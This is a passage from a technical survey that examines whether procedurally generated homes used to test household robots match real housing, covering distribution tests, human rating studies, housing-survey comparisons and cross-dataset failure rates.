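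Khanna and colleagues report a version of this test statistic, the *kernel inception distance*, which is an MMD calculated on the image features that FID uses. The distance from HM3D was 78.0 for ProcTHOR, 57.0 for HSSD, and 12.8 for Gibson, the same order as with FID.

The differences an MMD detects depend on k. Suppose k counts the yes-or-no features on which two homes match, such as whether they have an open kitchen, a step between rooms or a baby gate. Each feature then contributes 2(p − q)², where p is its share among scanned homes and q its share among generated ones. If 20% of scanned homes have a step and no generated ones do, the step contributes 0.08, which is easy to detect. If only 1% of scanned homes have a baby gate and no generated ones do, the gate contributes 0.0002. With 1,000 homes in each set, a feature found in half of all homes typically contributes about 0.001 through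 chance differences between the sets, five times as much as the missing gates.

This k would also miss errors in how features combine. Suppose a tenth of real homes have both a cluttered kitchen and a cluttered living room, and the rest have neither. A generator that furnishes rooms independently, as ProcTHOR mostly does, could produce the right share of each, but only 1% of its homes would have both. The MMD would be zero because the share of homes with each feature would match. A better k would compare whole homes, but there are so many possible combinations that a sample of a few hundred homes includes most of them once or never.

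The other test trains a classifier to distinguish scanned homes from generated ones. The researcher trains it on half of each set and tries it on the rest. If the two distributions are the same, it will be right about half the time. With equal numbers of both kinds, its long-run accuracy can't exceed

½ + d/2

where d is the total variation distance between the two mixes, so an accuracy of 90% would mean that d is at least 80%. Ben-David and colleagues' weaker distance rests on the same idea.

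A classifier trained to tell generated homes from scanned ones will use whichever differences are easiest to detect. If it is given images, it may learn that scanned walls have holes and generated ones don't, which reveals nothing about the mix of homes. A description without textures would be more useful, such as the size of each room, the objects in it and the gaps between pieces of furniture. If the classifier still succeeded, the researcher could check which of these features it relied on. If it failed, the two sets could still differ in anything the description left out.

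The test can also miss a difference because there are too few homes. If a researcher took the 181 HM3DSem scenes and 181 ProcTHOR houses and trained a classifier on half of each, about 181 homes would be left for testing. The classifier would need an accuracy of about 56% to be significantly better than guessing. If 10% of a generator's homes would have to be replaced to match the distribution of real homes, the expected accuracy would be at most 55%, so the generator could easily pass.

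Missing rare homes are much harder to detect. If a generator leaves out a kind of home that makes up 1% of real housing and is otherwise perfect, the best classifier is right 50.5% of the time. Telling that from the 50% expected from guessing, with a reasonable chance of success, takes about 62,000 test homes. A researcher who already suspected what was missing would need far fewer. About 300 random scans would have a 95% chance of including at least one such home, and the researcher could check the generator's rules to see whether it could make one. This only works for kinds of home the researcher thinks to look for, and nobody can list them all.

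A generator can match the average real home and still underestimate a robot's failure rate. Suppose that 99% of real homes have 300 objects and 1% have 1,300, so the average is 310, and a generator gives every home 310 objects. A test comparing the averages would find no difference. But a policy that fails 60% of the time in homes with 1,300 objects and 0.5% of the time in homes with about 300 would have a failure rate of about 1.1% in the real homes and 0.5% in the generated ones.

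### People as judges of generated rooms

Researchers who build generators more often show that people like the results. Raistrick and colleagues showed paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk pairs of images from Infinigen Indoors and one of four other systems. The workers chose the more realistic image and, ignoring furniture style, the more realistic layout. They preferred Infinigen's image in about 89% of pairs with ProcTHOR and Infinigen's layout in about 94%. Across all four systems, they preferred Infinigen's image in 79.5% of pairs and its layout in 76.0%.

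The paper does not state the number of workers. The percentages are consistent with about 150 answers per comparison, so the preference for Infinigen over ProcTHOR is unlikely to be due to chance. But each system used its own renderer, and Raistrick and colleagues warn that lighting and object quality may have affected the answers. The workers also looked for obvious errors, such as floating or overlapping furniture, and found them in 17.5% of Infinigen's images and 25.2% of ProcTHOR's. The error rates for the other three systems come from an earlier paper rather than this experiment.

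Yang and colleagues recruited 680 graduate students for three studies of Holodeck. In one, students compared 120 pairs of rooms from Holodeck and ProcTHOR, seen from above. Both systems could use the same large object library, which makes the comparison of how they choose and arrange objects fairer. Students could prefer either room or rate the two as equally good. They preferred Holodeck's choice of objects in 59.8% of answers, its layout in 56.9% and the room as a whole in 64.4%.

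In another of these studies, students ranked four ways of arranging the same objects. First place scored 1, second ½, third ⅓ and fourth ¼, so a method ranked at random would average 0.52. Holodeck's method scored 0.706, and putting everything along the walls scored 0.645. In kitchens, the two scored almost the same. Asking the language model for exact coordinates scored 0.364, no better than placing objects at random, because the objects often collided. Yang and colleagues asked the students to consider collisions and reachable space as well as realism, so a room in which a laundry rack blocked the way to the bed would have lost points.

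Pfaff and colleagues ran the best-designed of the studies. They recruited people in the United States through Prolific, a website for research participants, and collected 3,051 valid answers from 205 of them. Each participant saw 15 pairs of scenes in a 3D viewer, where they could rotate the room and inspect objects. They didn't know which system had made which scene, and the scenes were randomly placed on the left or right. For each pair, participants chose which scene looked more realistic and which followed the prompt better, with the two questions in random order.

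Participants found SceneSmith's rooms more realistic than those of five other systems in 92% of comparisons, on average. The rate was lowest, at 88.5%, against HSM, which builds rooms from learned patterns such as chairs around a table. For whole houses, SceneSmith was compared only with Holodeck, and participants found its houses more realistic in 80.3% of comparisons. The 95% interval for that figure is wide, from 63.5% to 91.0%, because there were far fewer comparisons.

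Pfaff and colleagues also compared SceneSmith with a version without the critic, which placed about a quarter fewer objects per room. Participants preferred the full system in 51.8% of comparisons, with an interval from 45.2% to 58.4%, which is consistent with chance. A robot reaching past the objects on a shelf could easily fail more often with a third more of them. Yet people found both amounts about equally realistic, which suggests that such ratings can't be used to set the amount of clutter.

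Newer papers also use human judgments of generated scenes. In *LogicEnvGen* (2026), 30 graduate students looked at top-down views of five systems' scenes and chose the best. Overall, they picked LogicEnvGen's in 51.5% of cases, compared with 20% expected from guessing. For *HOLODECK 2.0* (2025), people rated the quality of objects and scenes from 1 to 10 in online questionnaires with 35 scenes each.

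### Plausible homes and common homes

These studies asked raters whether a scene looked right, or which of two scenes looked better. The answers can reveal homes that should not exist, such as one with a wardrobe floating in the air, but they can't show whether a generator makes the right number of homes with a wardrobe in front of the radiator. A rater sees only one or a few scenes at a time and can't tell how many others look like them. Raters also never see the kinds of home that the generator fails to make, so their ratings can't reflect those omissions.

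The questions also favour tidy homes. Pfaff and colleagues advised participants to consider whether objects were "well-placed and appropriately sized". This helps raters spot a chair inside a table, but it also counts against a shoe in a doorway, which is badly placed but very common. Infinigen Indoors has the same preference, because its search rewards clear space in front of doors. A high rating for its layouts may partly show that the raters and the programmers agree about what a nice room looks like.

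A generator can therefore win such a comparison by leaving out untidy homes. Suppose that 30% of real homes are untidy, and that a rater who sees a tidy and an untidy room calls the tidy one more realistic 80% of the time. When both are tidy, the rater picks either with equal probability. Generator A copies the real mix exactly, and generator B makes only tidy homes. B's room wins

0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 80% = 59%

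of the comparisons, about the margin by which students preferred Holodeck's choice of objects to ProcTHOR's. If a policy fails 2% of the time in tidy homes and 12% in untidy ones, its failure rate is 5% under A, which is correct, and 2% under B. The raters would have chosen the generator that hides more than half of the failures.

Adding photographs or scans of real homes to the comparisons would help, but none of the three larger studies did this. Yang and colleagues included rooms designed by artists in their rating study, but those rooms also reflect someone's idea of a good room. If raters often mistook real homes for generated ones, or rated the real homes as less realistic, researchers would learn how much the raters' idea of realism differs from real housing.

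Raters who compared real and generated homes would face the same limit as the classifier, because they would be doing the same task. If a generator left out 1% of homes and got everything else right, even a perfect judge would identify the real home only 50.5% of the time. Finding out how common each kind of home is requires counting homes of each kind.

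## Checking layouts and clutter against housing surveys and household inventories

National housing surveys count homes of each kind, and they use random samples, which no collection of scans does. The largest American one is the American Housing Survey, whose 2025 round covers 183,500 homes, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *2025 American Housing Survey Sample Design and Weighting*. That is about a thousand times as many as the 181 labelled scans in HM3DSem. A smaller energy survey is more convenient for checking a generator. The U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes a table from it, *Structural and geographic characteristics of U.S. homes, by home size, 2024* (2026), that sorts homes by size and counts storeys, rooms, bedrooms and ceilings within each size.

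The English Housing Survey is similar, with the added strength that surveyors inspect a random sample of the homes whose households are interviewed, according to the housing ministry's *EHS 2024-25 Technical Report*. The latest figures on buildings come from 14,919 dwellings, according to the survey's *Technical notes and glossary*.

The US and England measure floor area differently. The EIA uses occupants' reports and includes basements, finished or heated attics and heated attached garages. The English figure covers all rooms, hallways and stairs but leaves out integral garages and balconies, according to the English Housing Survey's *Size of English Homes*. The surveys' averages therefore cannot safely be compared with each other, though a generator's houses can be compared with each survey separately.

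### ProcTHOR's houses and the housing stock

Deitke and colleagues show the floor areas and room counts of ProcTHOR-10K only as charts, so the ProcTHOR column below gives the limits implied by the generator's published rules. The house outline ranges from 2 by 2 metres at the smallest scale factor to 10 by 10 metres at the largest, before the program cuts the corners. A few room specifications set their own dimensions and could fall outside these limits.

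| Feature | ProcTHOR-10K | United States, 2024 | England, 2024 unless stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | About 10 to 480 m² | 24% under 93 m², 15% at least 279 m² | Average 96 m², roughly a tenth under 50 m² |
| Rooms | 1 to 10, including bathrooms | 16% have nine or more besides bathrooms | – |
| Storeys | Always one | 45% of houses have several storeys or split levels | – |
| Step-free route to the front door | The front door never opens | – | 18% (2025 factsheet) |
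| Ceiling height | 2.5 to 7 m | 51% have no ceiling above 2.44 m | – |
| Attached garage | Never | 43% | – |

The areas for England come from the English Housing Survey's *Chapter 1* (2025). The share with a step-free route comes from the Centre for Ageing Better's *Accessible homes factsheet 2025* (2025), which analyses data from the same survey.

The largest mismatch is in ceiling height. In 51% of American homes, no ceiling is higher than eight feet, which is just below ProcTHOR's minimum. The total variation distance d between ProcTHOR's houses and American homes is therefore at least 51%. A survey can give a lower bound on d in this way, but low ceilings, like skirting boards, hardly affect how often a robot fails.

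Stairs matter more, because ProcTHOR cannot make homes with more than one storey. The EIA asked about storeys and basements in houses but not in apartments or mobile homes. Of the 91 million houses, 41 million have several storeys or split levels. Even if none of the apartments or mobile homes had stairs inside, ProcTHOR could not make at least 31% of American homes. In the bound p_R ≤ u + w · p_G, u is the share of real homes that the generator leaves out, so the bound is at least 0.31, which is too loose to be much use for a policy that rarely fails. New houses have the same problem. Of the single-family homes built in 2025, 51.4% had two or more storeys, according to the National Association of Home Builders' *Two or More Story Home Starts Pull Back in 2025* (2026).

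A company could reasonably argue that one floor of a two-storey house looks much like a ProcTHOR house if its robot only does tasks that stay on one floor, such as emptying a dishwasher. Putting away laundry requires using the stairs when the bedrooms are upstairs. Even a robot that stays on the upper floor could fall down the stairs. The company would have to restrict the claimed failure rate to single-floor tasks and test separately what the robot does at the top of a staircase.

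Some of the smallest generated houses have no real counterpart. A ProcTHOR house can have a single room, so it is either just a bathroom or a home without one. Deitke and colleagues mention the case of a lone bathroom with a door to the outside. In the United States, 99.8% of homes have a full bathroom. Studio flats are common, but they differ from these one-room houses because they have a separate bathroom.

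Large homes are also missing. ProcTHOR's homes have at most ten rooms, including bathrooms. An American home with nine rooms besides its bathrooms therefore fits only if it has a single bathroom, and homes with more than nine such rooms don't fit. In 68% of American homes, at least three rooms are neither bedrooms nor bathrooms. These may include dining rooms, studies or laundry rooms, but ProcTHOR would have to make each one a kitchen or a living room.

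ProcTHOR's range of floor areas is wide enough to cover most real homes, and Deitke and colleagues point out that it is wider than that of the scanned collections, which lean towards large houses. This doesn't ensure that each size goes with the right kind of home. ProcTHOR's four-room houses, which have one bedroom, average about 100 m² after the corner cuts. Of the 14.1 million one-bedroom homes in the United States, 12.5 million (89%) are smaller than 93 m², so the average four-room ProcTHOR house is larger than about nine in ten of them. England's flats are also small, averaging 60 m² in 2023 according to *Lock, stock and new solar panels*, an article by the British mortgage lender Nationwide.

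The same figures can be used to test Infinigen Indoors, whose room sizes are meant to match a typical US household's. The room sizes add up to 92 m² for a one-bedroom home with a dining room, so its typical home of this kind would also be among the largest tenth or so. Infinigen attaches a garage to a ground-floor living room with probability 0.4, while 62% of American houses have an attached garage. The probability is closer to the 43% share for all American homes, but many of the homes without an attached garage are apartments, which Infinigen doesn't make.

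### Features that occur together

A generator can have the right share of every feature and still produce the wrong homes, because features occur together. English data on wheelchair access show how large the error can be. The Centre for Ageing Better gives the shares of homes with each of four features:

| Feature | Share of English homes |
|---|---|
| Toilet on the entrance level | 67% |
| Wide enough doorways and space to move around | 40% |
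| Front-door threshold without obstructions | 29% |
| No steps up to the front door | 18% |

If the features were independent, the share of homes with all four would be 0.67 × 0.40 × 0.29 × 0.18, or 1.4%. The actual share is 13%, according to Housing LIN's *The state of accessible housing* (2025), a summary of the same factsheet. A generator that drew each feature separately at the correct rate would therefore produce about a ninth as many fully accessible homes as it should. A wheeled robot that brings in parcels needs most of these features at once, so its failure rate in the generated homes would be too high, even though the share of homes with each feature matched the survey.

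When a survey publishes only separate totals for two features, the share of homes with both can only be narrowed to a range. For example, 45% of American houses have several storeys or split levels, and 43% have a basement, which usually means stairs too. The EIA doesn't publish how many have both. If every house with a basement also had several levels, 45% of houses would have stairs. If no house had both, 88% would.

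The EIA breaks down both figures by home size. Working out the limits for each size and adding them up narrows the range to between 46% and 81%, so cross-tabulation helps, though the range is still wide. The share of houses with several levels is 18% among those under 1,000 square feet and 63% among those of 3,000 square feet or more.

As tables become more detailed, their cells soon contain too few sampled households for reliable estimates. The EIA estimates that 50,000 American homes have three or more storeys and less than 1,000 square feet, but the relative standard error of that estimate is 41%. It withholds a figure if fewer than ten sampled households fall into a cell or the relative standard error exceeds 50%. Each additional feature divides the sample further, so even the American Housing Survey could not fill a table of every combination of features that might make a robot fail.

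### Floor plans and the kitchens of RoboCasa365

Housing surveys count rooms but rarely record how the rooms connect or how wide the passages are. One exception is the figure that 40% of English homes have doorways and circulation space wide enough for a wheelchair, but this is a yes-or-no judgment that doesn't give the widths.

Collections of real floor plans contain more information about layouts than housing surveys do. The *Zillow Indoor Dataset* (Cruz, Hutchcroft and colleagues, 2021) has panoramic photographs and floor plans of 1,524 American homes, including the positions of doors and windows. *Swiss Dwellings* (2022) contains the geometry of more than 40,000 Swiss apartments, and *ResPlan* (2025) contains 17,000 residential plans. A researcher could use these plans to count how many kitchens open off the living room, which Infinigen Indoors never allows, and how many are fully open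 to it, a share that ProcTHOR sets at 37.5%. The researcher could also move a simulated robot's base through each plan to find the narrowest gap on its route.

These collections are not random samples of housing, and they describe mostly empty homes. Zillow's photographers worked in unfurnished houses. A corridor that is 90 centimetres wide on the plan may be 50 centimetres wide with a shoe rack in it.

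For *RoboCasa365*, a simulated benchmark for household robots, Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues (2026) copied furnished kitchens from 50 homes in various parts of the United States that had active listings on Zillow, a property website. They reproduced each kitchen's floor plan as closely as they could. They then made 50 "styles", each a selection of appliances, fixtures and surface textures, and combined every layout with every style to get 2,500 kitchens.

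Because these layouts come from real listings, they are better evidence about American kitchens than layouts generated from a programmer's rules. But the 2,500 kitchens have only 50 floor plans. If 2% of American kitchens have a particular awkward layout, a random sample of 50 kitchens would have a 36% chance of including none of them. The researchers chose the homes for variety in location, and only from homes on the market, so the kitchens share HSSD's bias towards homes for sale.

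Combining every layout with every style also removes the link between them. A narrow kitchen with one row of cupboards gets the most expensive fridge as often as a large kitchen with an island does. In real homes, money affects both the size of the kitchen and what is in it, and a large fridge door is harder to open in a narrow kitchen. The full combination is useful for training because a policy sees each appliance in many settings, but as a base distribution it has the same fault as a generator that draws the four accessibility features independently.

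Nasiriany and colleagues ran most of their evaluations in ten kitchens from the original version of the benchmark, not in the copied kitchens. The original version's designers compiled a list of common floor plans from home planning and architecture magazines, according to *RoboCasa* (2024). The listings therefore mainly determine where policies train, while most testing takes place in kitchens based on the magazine floor plans.

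In one experiment, however, four models were tested in the copied kitchens, where they had also trained. The best averaged a 20% success rate across 50 tasks, with 43% on single-skill tasks and under 10% on longer ones. At such high failure rates, a better mix of kitchens would hardly change the conclusion about the robot.

### Counting possessions

Housing surveys contain almost nothing about clutter. The English Housing Survey publishes tables on parking, damp, repairs, heating, rents and people's satisfaction with their homes, but no table heading covers what people own or where they keep it. The EIA asked Americans how many months a year they use their hot tub, but not whether they had to step over things to cross the living room.

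The best-known count of household possessions comes from *Life at Home in the Twenty-First Century* (Arnold, Graesch and colleagues, 2012), by anthropologists and archaeologists at the University of California, Los Angeles. In the early 2000s, they photographed the homes of 32 middle-class Los Angeles families, each with two working parents and school-age children, and counted the visible objects. In the first home they counted, the living room and two bedrooms alone contained 2,260 visible objects, excluding anything in drawers and cupboards or hidden behind other things.

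An average ProcTHOR house has about 75 objects, so the three rooms in Los Angeles had 30 times as many as a whole generated house. They averaged about 750 objects each, more than ten times SceneSmith's average of 71 per room. But the anthropologists counted individual possessions, so a shelf of 200 books could add 200 to the total, while a simulator may represent the whole row as one object. The difference matters for a robot that has to fetch a particular book, but not for one that only vacuums around the shelf.

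The ratio of 30 therefore doesn't measure how much emptier ProcTHOR's houses are than real ones. A fairer comparison would count objects the same way in both, for example by counting the separate objects on each square metre of worktop, or those a robot would hit on its way across the room. Someone could recount the photographs this way, since a photograph of a floor shows where the toys are as well as how many there are.

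The Los Angeles count covers only 32 families at a busy stage of life, and the 2,260 objects belonged to one of them. In England, 26% of households have dependent children and 34% consist of one person. A retired widow's living room may have more ornaments and fewer toys. Possessions have also changed since the early 2000s, as phones have replaced shelves of discs and added charging cables. A generator that put the Los Angeles number of objects in every home would probably produce too much clutter on average, though nobody knows by how much.

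### Small homes and cluttered homes

Clutter may also be more common in small homes, because the same belongings have less space. The English figures give some indirect support. Private renters average 76 m² for 2.3 people, or about 33 m² each, while owner-occupiers average 110 m² for about 2.2 people, or 50 m² each. If both groups owned the same amount per person, renters' homes would hold about 50% more belongings per square metre. Renters may well own less, though, because they move more often and their homes may come furnished.

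Children could strengthen the link between floor area and clutter. They live in about 32% of privately rented and 31% of socially rented homes, but in only 7% of homes whose owners have paid off the mortgage. Social homes are the smallest, averaging 66 m², and 26% are under 50 m². According to the English Housing Survey, 3% of English households are overcrowded and 40% have rooms to spare by the official standard, which compares the number of bedrooms with the people who need them. These figures suggest that a generator shouldn't draw clutter independently of floor area, although none of them measures toys on the floor.

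The effect on a failure rate can be large. In an invented example, 24% of homes are small (the American share under 93 m²) and 24% are cluttered. A policy fails 30% of the time in homes that are both, because it has no room to go around things, and 1% of the time in all others.

| How size and clutter are related | Homes that are both small and cluttered | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only large homes are cluttered | 0% | 1.0% |
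| Unrelated | 5.8% | 2.7% |
| Every small home is cluttered, and no large one is | 24% | 8.0% |

All three populations have the same share of small homes and the same share of cluttered homes, so a tester could not distinguish them by checking the generator against a survey of floor areas and a separate inventory of possessions.

Unlike floor area, clutter also changes during the day. A surveyor who visits by appointment at two in the afternoon might record a clear worktop, and an anthropologist's photograph shows only one moment. No survey or inventory described here reports what share of the day a kitchen has a full sink, a wet floor or a phone cable hanging over the edge of the counter.

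People also ask a robot to clear up when there is a mess, rather than at random times. Suppose a kitchen is messy for 15% of the waking day, mostly after meals, and the policy fails 20% of the time when it is messy and 2% otherwise. The failure rate averaged over the day would be 4.7%, but if 80% of requests come while the kitchen is messy, the rate for actual requests is 16.4%. To estimate the rate for requests, researchers would have to know what the home looks like when its owner calls the robot, which depends on habits that may only form once people have a robot.

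## One policy tested under several distributions of homes

A housing survey can show that a generator makes too few small flats, but not how much this changes a robot's failure rate. Researchers can measure the effect by running the same policy in several sets of homes, as Khanna and colleagues did when they introduced HSSD.

### Five sets of homes

In the task, a simulated wheeled robot starts at a random point indoors and must find an object of a named type (bed, chair, sofa, television, plant or toilet). It succeeds if it stops within 10 centimetres of a spot that is at most a metre from the object and from which the object is visible. The policy receives images from one colour camera and the robot's position and heading.

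Khanna and colleagues trained policies with the same network design on five sets of scenes: 64 AI2-iTHOR rooms, 10,000 ProcTHOR houses, 122 HSSD houses, 56 MP3D buildings and 145 HM3DSem homes. They trained three policies on each set, then tested the policies in scenes that none of them had trained in: 13 AI2-iTHOR rooms, 1,000 ProcTHOR houses, 40 HSSD houses, 10 MP3D buildings and 36 HM3DSem homes. The robot and simulator were the same throughout, so only the scenes changed. The table converts the success rates to failure rates, averaged over the three trainings.

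| Policy trained in | iTHOR | ProcTHOR | HSSD | MP3D | HM3DSem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iTHOR | 22% | 70% | 87% | 94% | 94% |
| ProcTHOR | 33% | 19% | 68% | 92% | 87% |
| HSSD | 73% | 90% | 45% | 86% | 81% |
| MP3D | – | – | – | 68% | 68% |
| HM3DSem | – | – | – | 69% | 52% |

The ProcTHOR policy fails 19% of the time in new ProcTHOR houses and 87% of the time in HM3DSem, a set of scans of real homes. The HSSD policy fails 45% of the time in HSSD and 81% of the time in HM3DSem. Neither policy's failure rate in synthetic homes is a usable forecast of its rate in the scans.

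The test set also determines which policy looks better. In ProcTHOR's houses, the ProcTHOR policy fails 19% of the time and the HSSD policy 90%. In HSSD and in both sets of scans, the HSSD policy fails less often than the ProcTHOR policy. With HM3DSem as the stand-in for real homes, the mean maximum rank violation for the iTHOR, ProcTHOR and HSSD policies is 10.9 percentage points when they are tested in ProcTHOR and zero when they are tested in HSSD.

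That comparison favours HSSD unfairly, because every policy has an advantage in the kind of scene it trained in, and the HSSD policy is the best of the three on the scans. A fairer check leaves out the policy that trained in the test scenes. In ProcTHOR, the iTHOR policy then does better than the HSSD policy, the reverse of their order on the scans. In HSSD, the ProcTHOR policy does better than the iTHOR policy, as it does on the scans. But iTHOR and ProcTHOR share their object models, so the iTHOR policy still has an advantage in ProcTHOR.

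The ProcTHOR and HSSD policies differ by 6.6 points in HM3DSem, about six times the standard error of the difference. That standard error covers only variation between training runs, not variation from the choice of the 36 test homes. The MP3D results depend on only ten buildings.

### Familiar scenes, objects and layouts

Much of the failure in the scans comes from the policies' unfamiliarity with them. Khanna and colleagues continued training the synthetic policies in HM3DSem's training homes and tested them again in its 36 other homes. The difference between HSSD and ProcTHOR then disappeared, and all the policies failed between 51.5% and 52.2% of the time, whether they had started in 60 houses or 10,000. A policy trained only in HM3DSem failed 51.9% of the time.

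This doesn't show what was unfamiliar, because the scans differ from synthetic houses in their images, objects and layouts, and the experiment changed all three together. Some comparisons in the table help to separate them.

The iTHOR policy gives the best evidence about layout. It fails 22% of the time in iTHOR's single rooms and 70% of the time in ProcTHOR's houses, which contain the same kinds of object models but usually have several rooms. Most of the 48-point increase probably comes from having to search beyond one room. Layout may not explain all of it, because ProcTHOR also varies wall colours and lighting, and the policy was trained in only 64 rooms.

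Layout size does not fully explain the HSSD policy's failures either. The policy fails twice as often in ProcTHOR's houses as in HSSD's, even though ProcTHOR's have many short trips, which should make the search easier. Unfamiliar objects and images are the most likely reasons. To separate the two, researchers could refurnish HSSD's houses with ProcTHOR's object models, keeping the walls and furniture positions, and run the same policies again.

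Khanna and colleagues also examined 100 failures in HM3DSem by a policy trained in HSSD and then in the scans. In 33 of them, the robot never explored the part of the home with the target, and in 14 the target was on another floor. In another six, the robot reached a correct object that nobody had labelled, so the test counted a success as a failure. A generator that makes only single-floor homes could not reproduce the 14 failures involving another floor, and the six labelling errors come from the annotations, not the homes.

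### Houses matched for size

HSSD has far fewer houses than ProcTHOR, and they are larger. To check whether either difference explained the results, Khanna and colleagues picked 122 ProcTHOR houses whose navigable areas matched those of HSSD's 122 training houses as closely as possible. They also drew 60 houses at random from each group of 122. Every house supplied 1,000 training episodes.

The policy trained on 122 matched ProcTHOR houses failed 90.7% of the time in HM3DSem, compared with 80.9% for the policy trained on 122 HSSD houses. In MP3D the rates were 94.5% and 85.6%. HSSD policies also did better when each dataset supplied 60 houses. HSSD's advantage therefore doesn't come from larger houses or from the number of houses. It could come from its object models, the density of its rooms, its floor plans or its appearance.

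Using all 10,000 ProcTHOR houses instead of the matched 122 lowered the failure rate by 3.2 points in HM3DSem and 2.8 in MP3D. Khanna and colleagues call the improvement marginal. It is small next to a failure rate of 87%, but the number of successes in HM3DSem rose by about a third. The two ProcTHOR sets also differ in their mix of house sizes, which may explain part of the gain.

### From ten houses to ten thousand

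Deitke and colleagues had already tested the effect of the number of houses. They trained policies in 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 ProcTHOR houses, stopping each when it succeeded in 80% of its training attempts, and ran them in four other sets of scenes without further training. One was ArchitecTHOR, ten houses that 3D artists made for testing. These are the failure rates:

| Training houses | ArchitecTHOR | RoboTHOR | AI2-iTHOR | HM3D |
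|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 91% | 71% | 98% |
| 100 | 81% | 79% | 58% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 67% | 47% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 73% | 56% | 35% | 90% |

Deitke and colleagues conclude that performance improves with more training houses. In RoboTHOR and AI2-iTHOR, it improves at every step, and the failure rate falls by 23 or 24 percentage points between 100 houses and 10,000. In HM3D, the same increase leaves the failure rate unchanged, and the policy trained on 1,000 houses does worse than the one trained on 100. The table gives no error margins, so that worse result may be due to chance.

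The artist-made scenes run in the same simulator as ProcTHOR and share many of its objects, so more houses seem to help a policy handle new arrangements of familiar objects. Generating more houses cannot add anything that ProcTHOR's rules and object library leave out.

Changing the mix of houses might help more than adding houses. Deitke and colleagues trained another policy on 10,000 larger houses they had made to resemble HM3D. It failed 87% of the time in HM3D before any training there, compared with 91% for the ordinary policy. But they also gave it a larger network and sharper images, and trained it on only the six targets in the HM3D test, so the larger houses may have contributed little.

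### Navigation scores in 2026

The scores above date from 2022 and 2023, and policies have improved a great deal since then. *AERR-Nav* (2026) reports a system that fails 27.7% of the time in HM3D. *Bridging the 2D-3D Gap* (2026) reports rates of 26.4% for its own system and 23.8% for another, ApexNav. None of the three was trained on the task in these scans.

These rates aren't directly comparable with Khanna and colleagues', because the success rules differ. *Bridging the 2D-3D Gap* requires the robot to stop within 0.3 metres of the target, while *Hierarchical Fast-Slow ReAct Agent for Zero-Shot Object-Goal Navigation* (2026) allows one metre if the target is visible from there.

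The failure rates of newer systems still depend on the test set. AERR-Nav fails 52.1% of the time in MP3D, almost twice its rate in HM3D, though both consist of scans of real buildings. The usual MP3D test has 21 kinds of target, including towels and cushions, while HM3D's has six. MP3D's buildings are also larger and more often have several floors. The higher failure rate therefore reflects both harder targets and different buildings.

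If a robot can search only one floor, the share of episodes that require a change of floor sets its minimum failure rate. *Room-Mediated Co-occurrence for Zero-Shot Object-Centric Semantic Navigation via Frontier Scoring* (2026) describes such a system. It fails 46.1% of the time overall, and 14.6% of HM3D's test episodes require a change of floor, so almost a third of its failures are unavoidable.

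### Changing one factor at a time

To learn which difference between homes matters, researchers can change one factor of a scene and keep the rest the same. Comparing whole sets of homes doesn't show this. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed scenes this way in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves objects, mostly on tables. It tested ten vision-language-action models, policies that take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. On the unchanged tasks, the models failed 2% to 24% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points each type of change added to the failure rate, averaged over the ten models.

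| What changed | Average increase in failures |
|---|---|
| Camera position, angle or field of view | 62 points |
| Starting pose of the arm | 60 points |
| Noise or blur in the images | 40 points |
| Object layout | 30 points |
| Lighting | 30 points |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 points |
| Background textures | 23 points |

The effect on a forecast also depends on how wrong the generator's frequencies are. If a condition occurs in a share q_R of real homes and q_G of generated ones, and the policy fails with probability f₁ when it is present and f₀ when it is absent, the distribution gap from that condition alone is

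(q_R − q_G) · (f₁ − f₀)

The policy π0 failed 14.6 percentage points more often under changed lighting and 78.4 points more often with a changed camera. If a generator's share of such cases were wrong by 10 points, its estimate of π0's failure rate would be off by about 1.5 points for lighting and 7.8 points for the camera.

A home can affect both the camera and the arm's starting pose, although these look like properties of the robot. If a bin stands in front of the worktop, a mobile robot has to park somewhere else and reach for the cup from another angle. So the 30 points for object layout may understate how much the positions of furniture and floor clutter matter.

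The size of each effect also depends on how large a change the researchers made. They moved the camera to as much as twice its original distance, which may be more than a household robot would experience. Different ranges could change the order of the effects in the table.

*DIVA* (2026) lists how many of LIBERO-Plus's 10,030 test cases belong to each factor, from 1,076 for background textures to 1,601 for image noise. This mix affects which policy scores better. Over all the cases, π0 fails 46.4% of the time and its variant π0-fast 38.4%. If only lighting, background and object layout are counted, with equal weight, π0 fails 21.6% of the time and π0-fast 28.3%. The order reverses because π0-fast fails much less often when the camera is moved, and camera cases make up 16% of the benchmark.

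### Moved targets and added objects

Fei and colleagues tested two kinds of layout change, adding objects and moving the object the robot has to pick up. For five of the models, including π0, adding objects barely increased the failure rate, while moving the target object increased it a lot. Judging by this result, it is more important for a generator to get the positions of objects right than their number.

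But the models may have tolerated clutter because they reached for a remembered spot instead of following the instruction. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, one model's success on a group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success dropped almost to zero, and the models often still reached for the original object. An extra tin of soup elsewhere on the table wouldn't confuse a policy that does this. A household robot has to use the instruction, so clutter could affect it much more.

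Other experiments do find large effects of clutter. In *Distracted Robot*, Rasouli, Alban and colleagues (2025) added between 1 and 12 everyday objects to simulated scenes, keeping them away from the target and never letting them hide more than half of it. Across 6,000 scenes, the failure rate rose from 29% to 53% for π0 and from 26% to 52% for another policy, CogACT. Both would fail about 90% of the time if touching any added object also counted as a failure, which is probably the better measure when the objects are fragile, such as wine glasses.

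The kind of clutter also affects failure rates. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) tested policies with up to seven extra objects that the policies had handled in training. Existing policies succeeded at least 80% of the time with no extra objects and less than 10% of the time in heavier clutter. Policies with an added step to locate the relevant objects succeeded about 80% of the time with seven extra objects. If a generator places the right number of objects but makes them all easy to tell apart, the estimated failure rate could therefore be too low.

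The newest of these experiments, *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026), used procedurally generated houses of the ProcTHOR type from Kim and colleagues' collection, with loose objects moved close to the target. The best policy tested on this task, apart from one system built around a separate planner, failed 82% of the time. Every policy succeeded less than half as often with five or more objects nearby as with none. Almost all of the extra failures in the more cluttered scenes came from reaching for the wrong object.

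Guru and colleagues deliberately crowded the target, so the 82% does not describe a typical home. They also measured real clutter by having an AI model count the objects within one and a half target-widths of the target in 396 recordings from DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations in real places.

| Objects near the target | Share of DROID recordings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13.6% |
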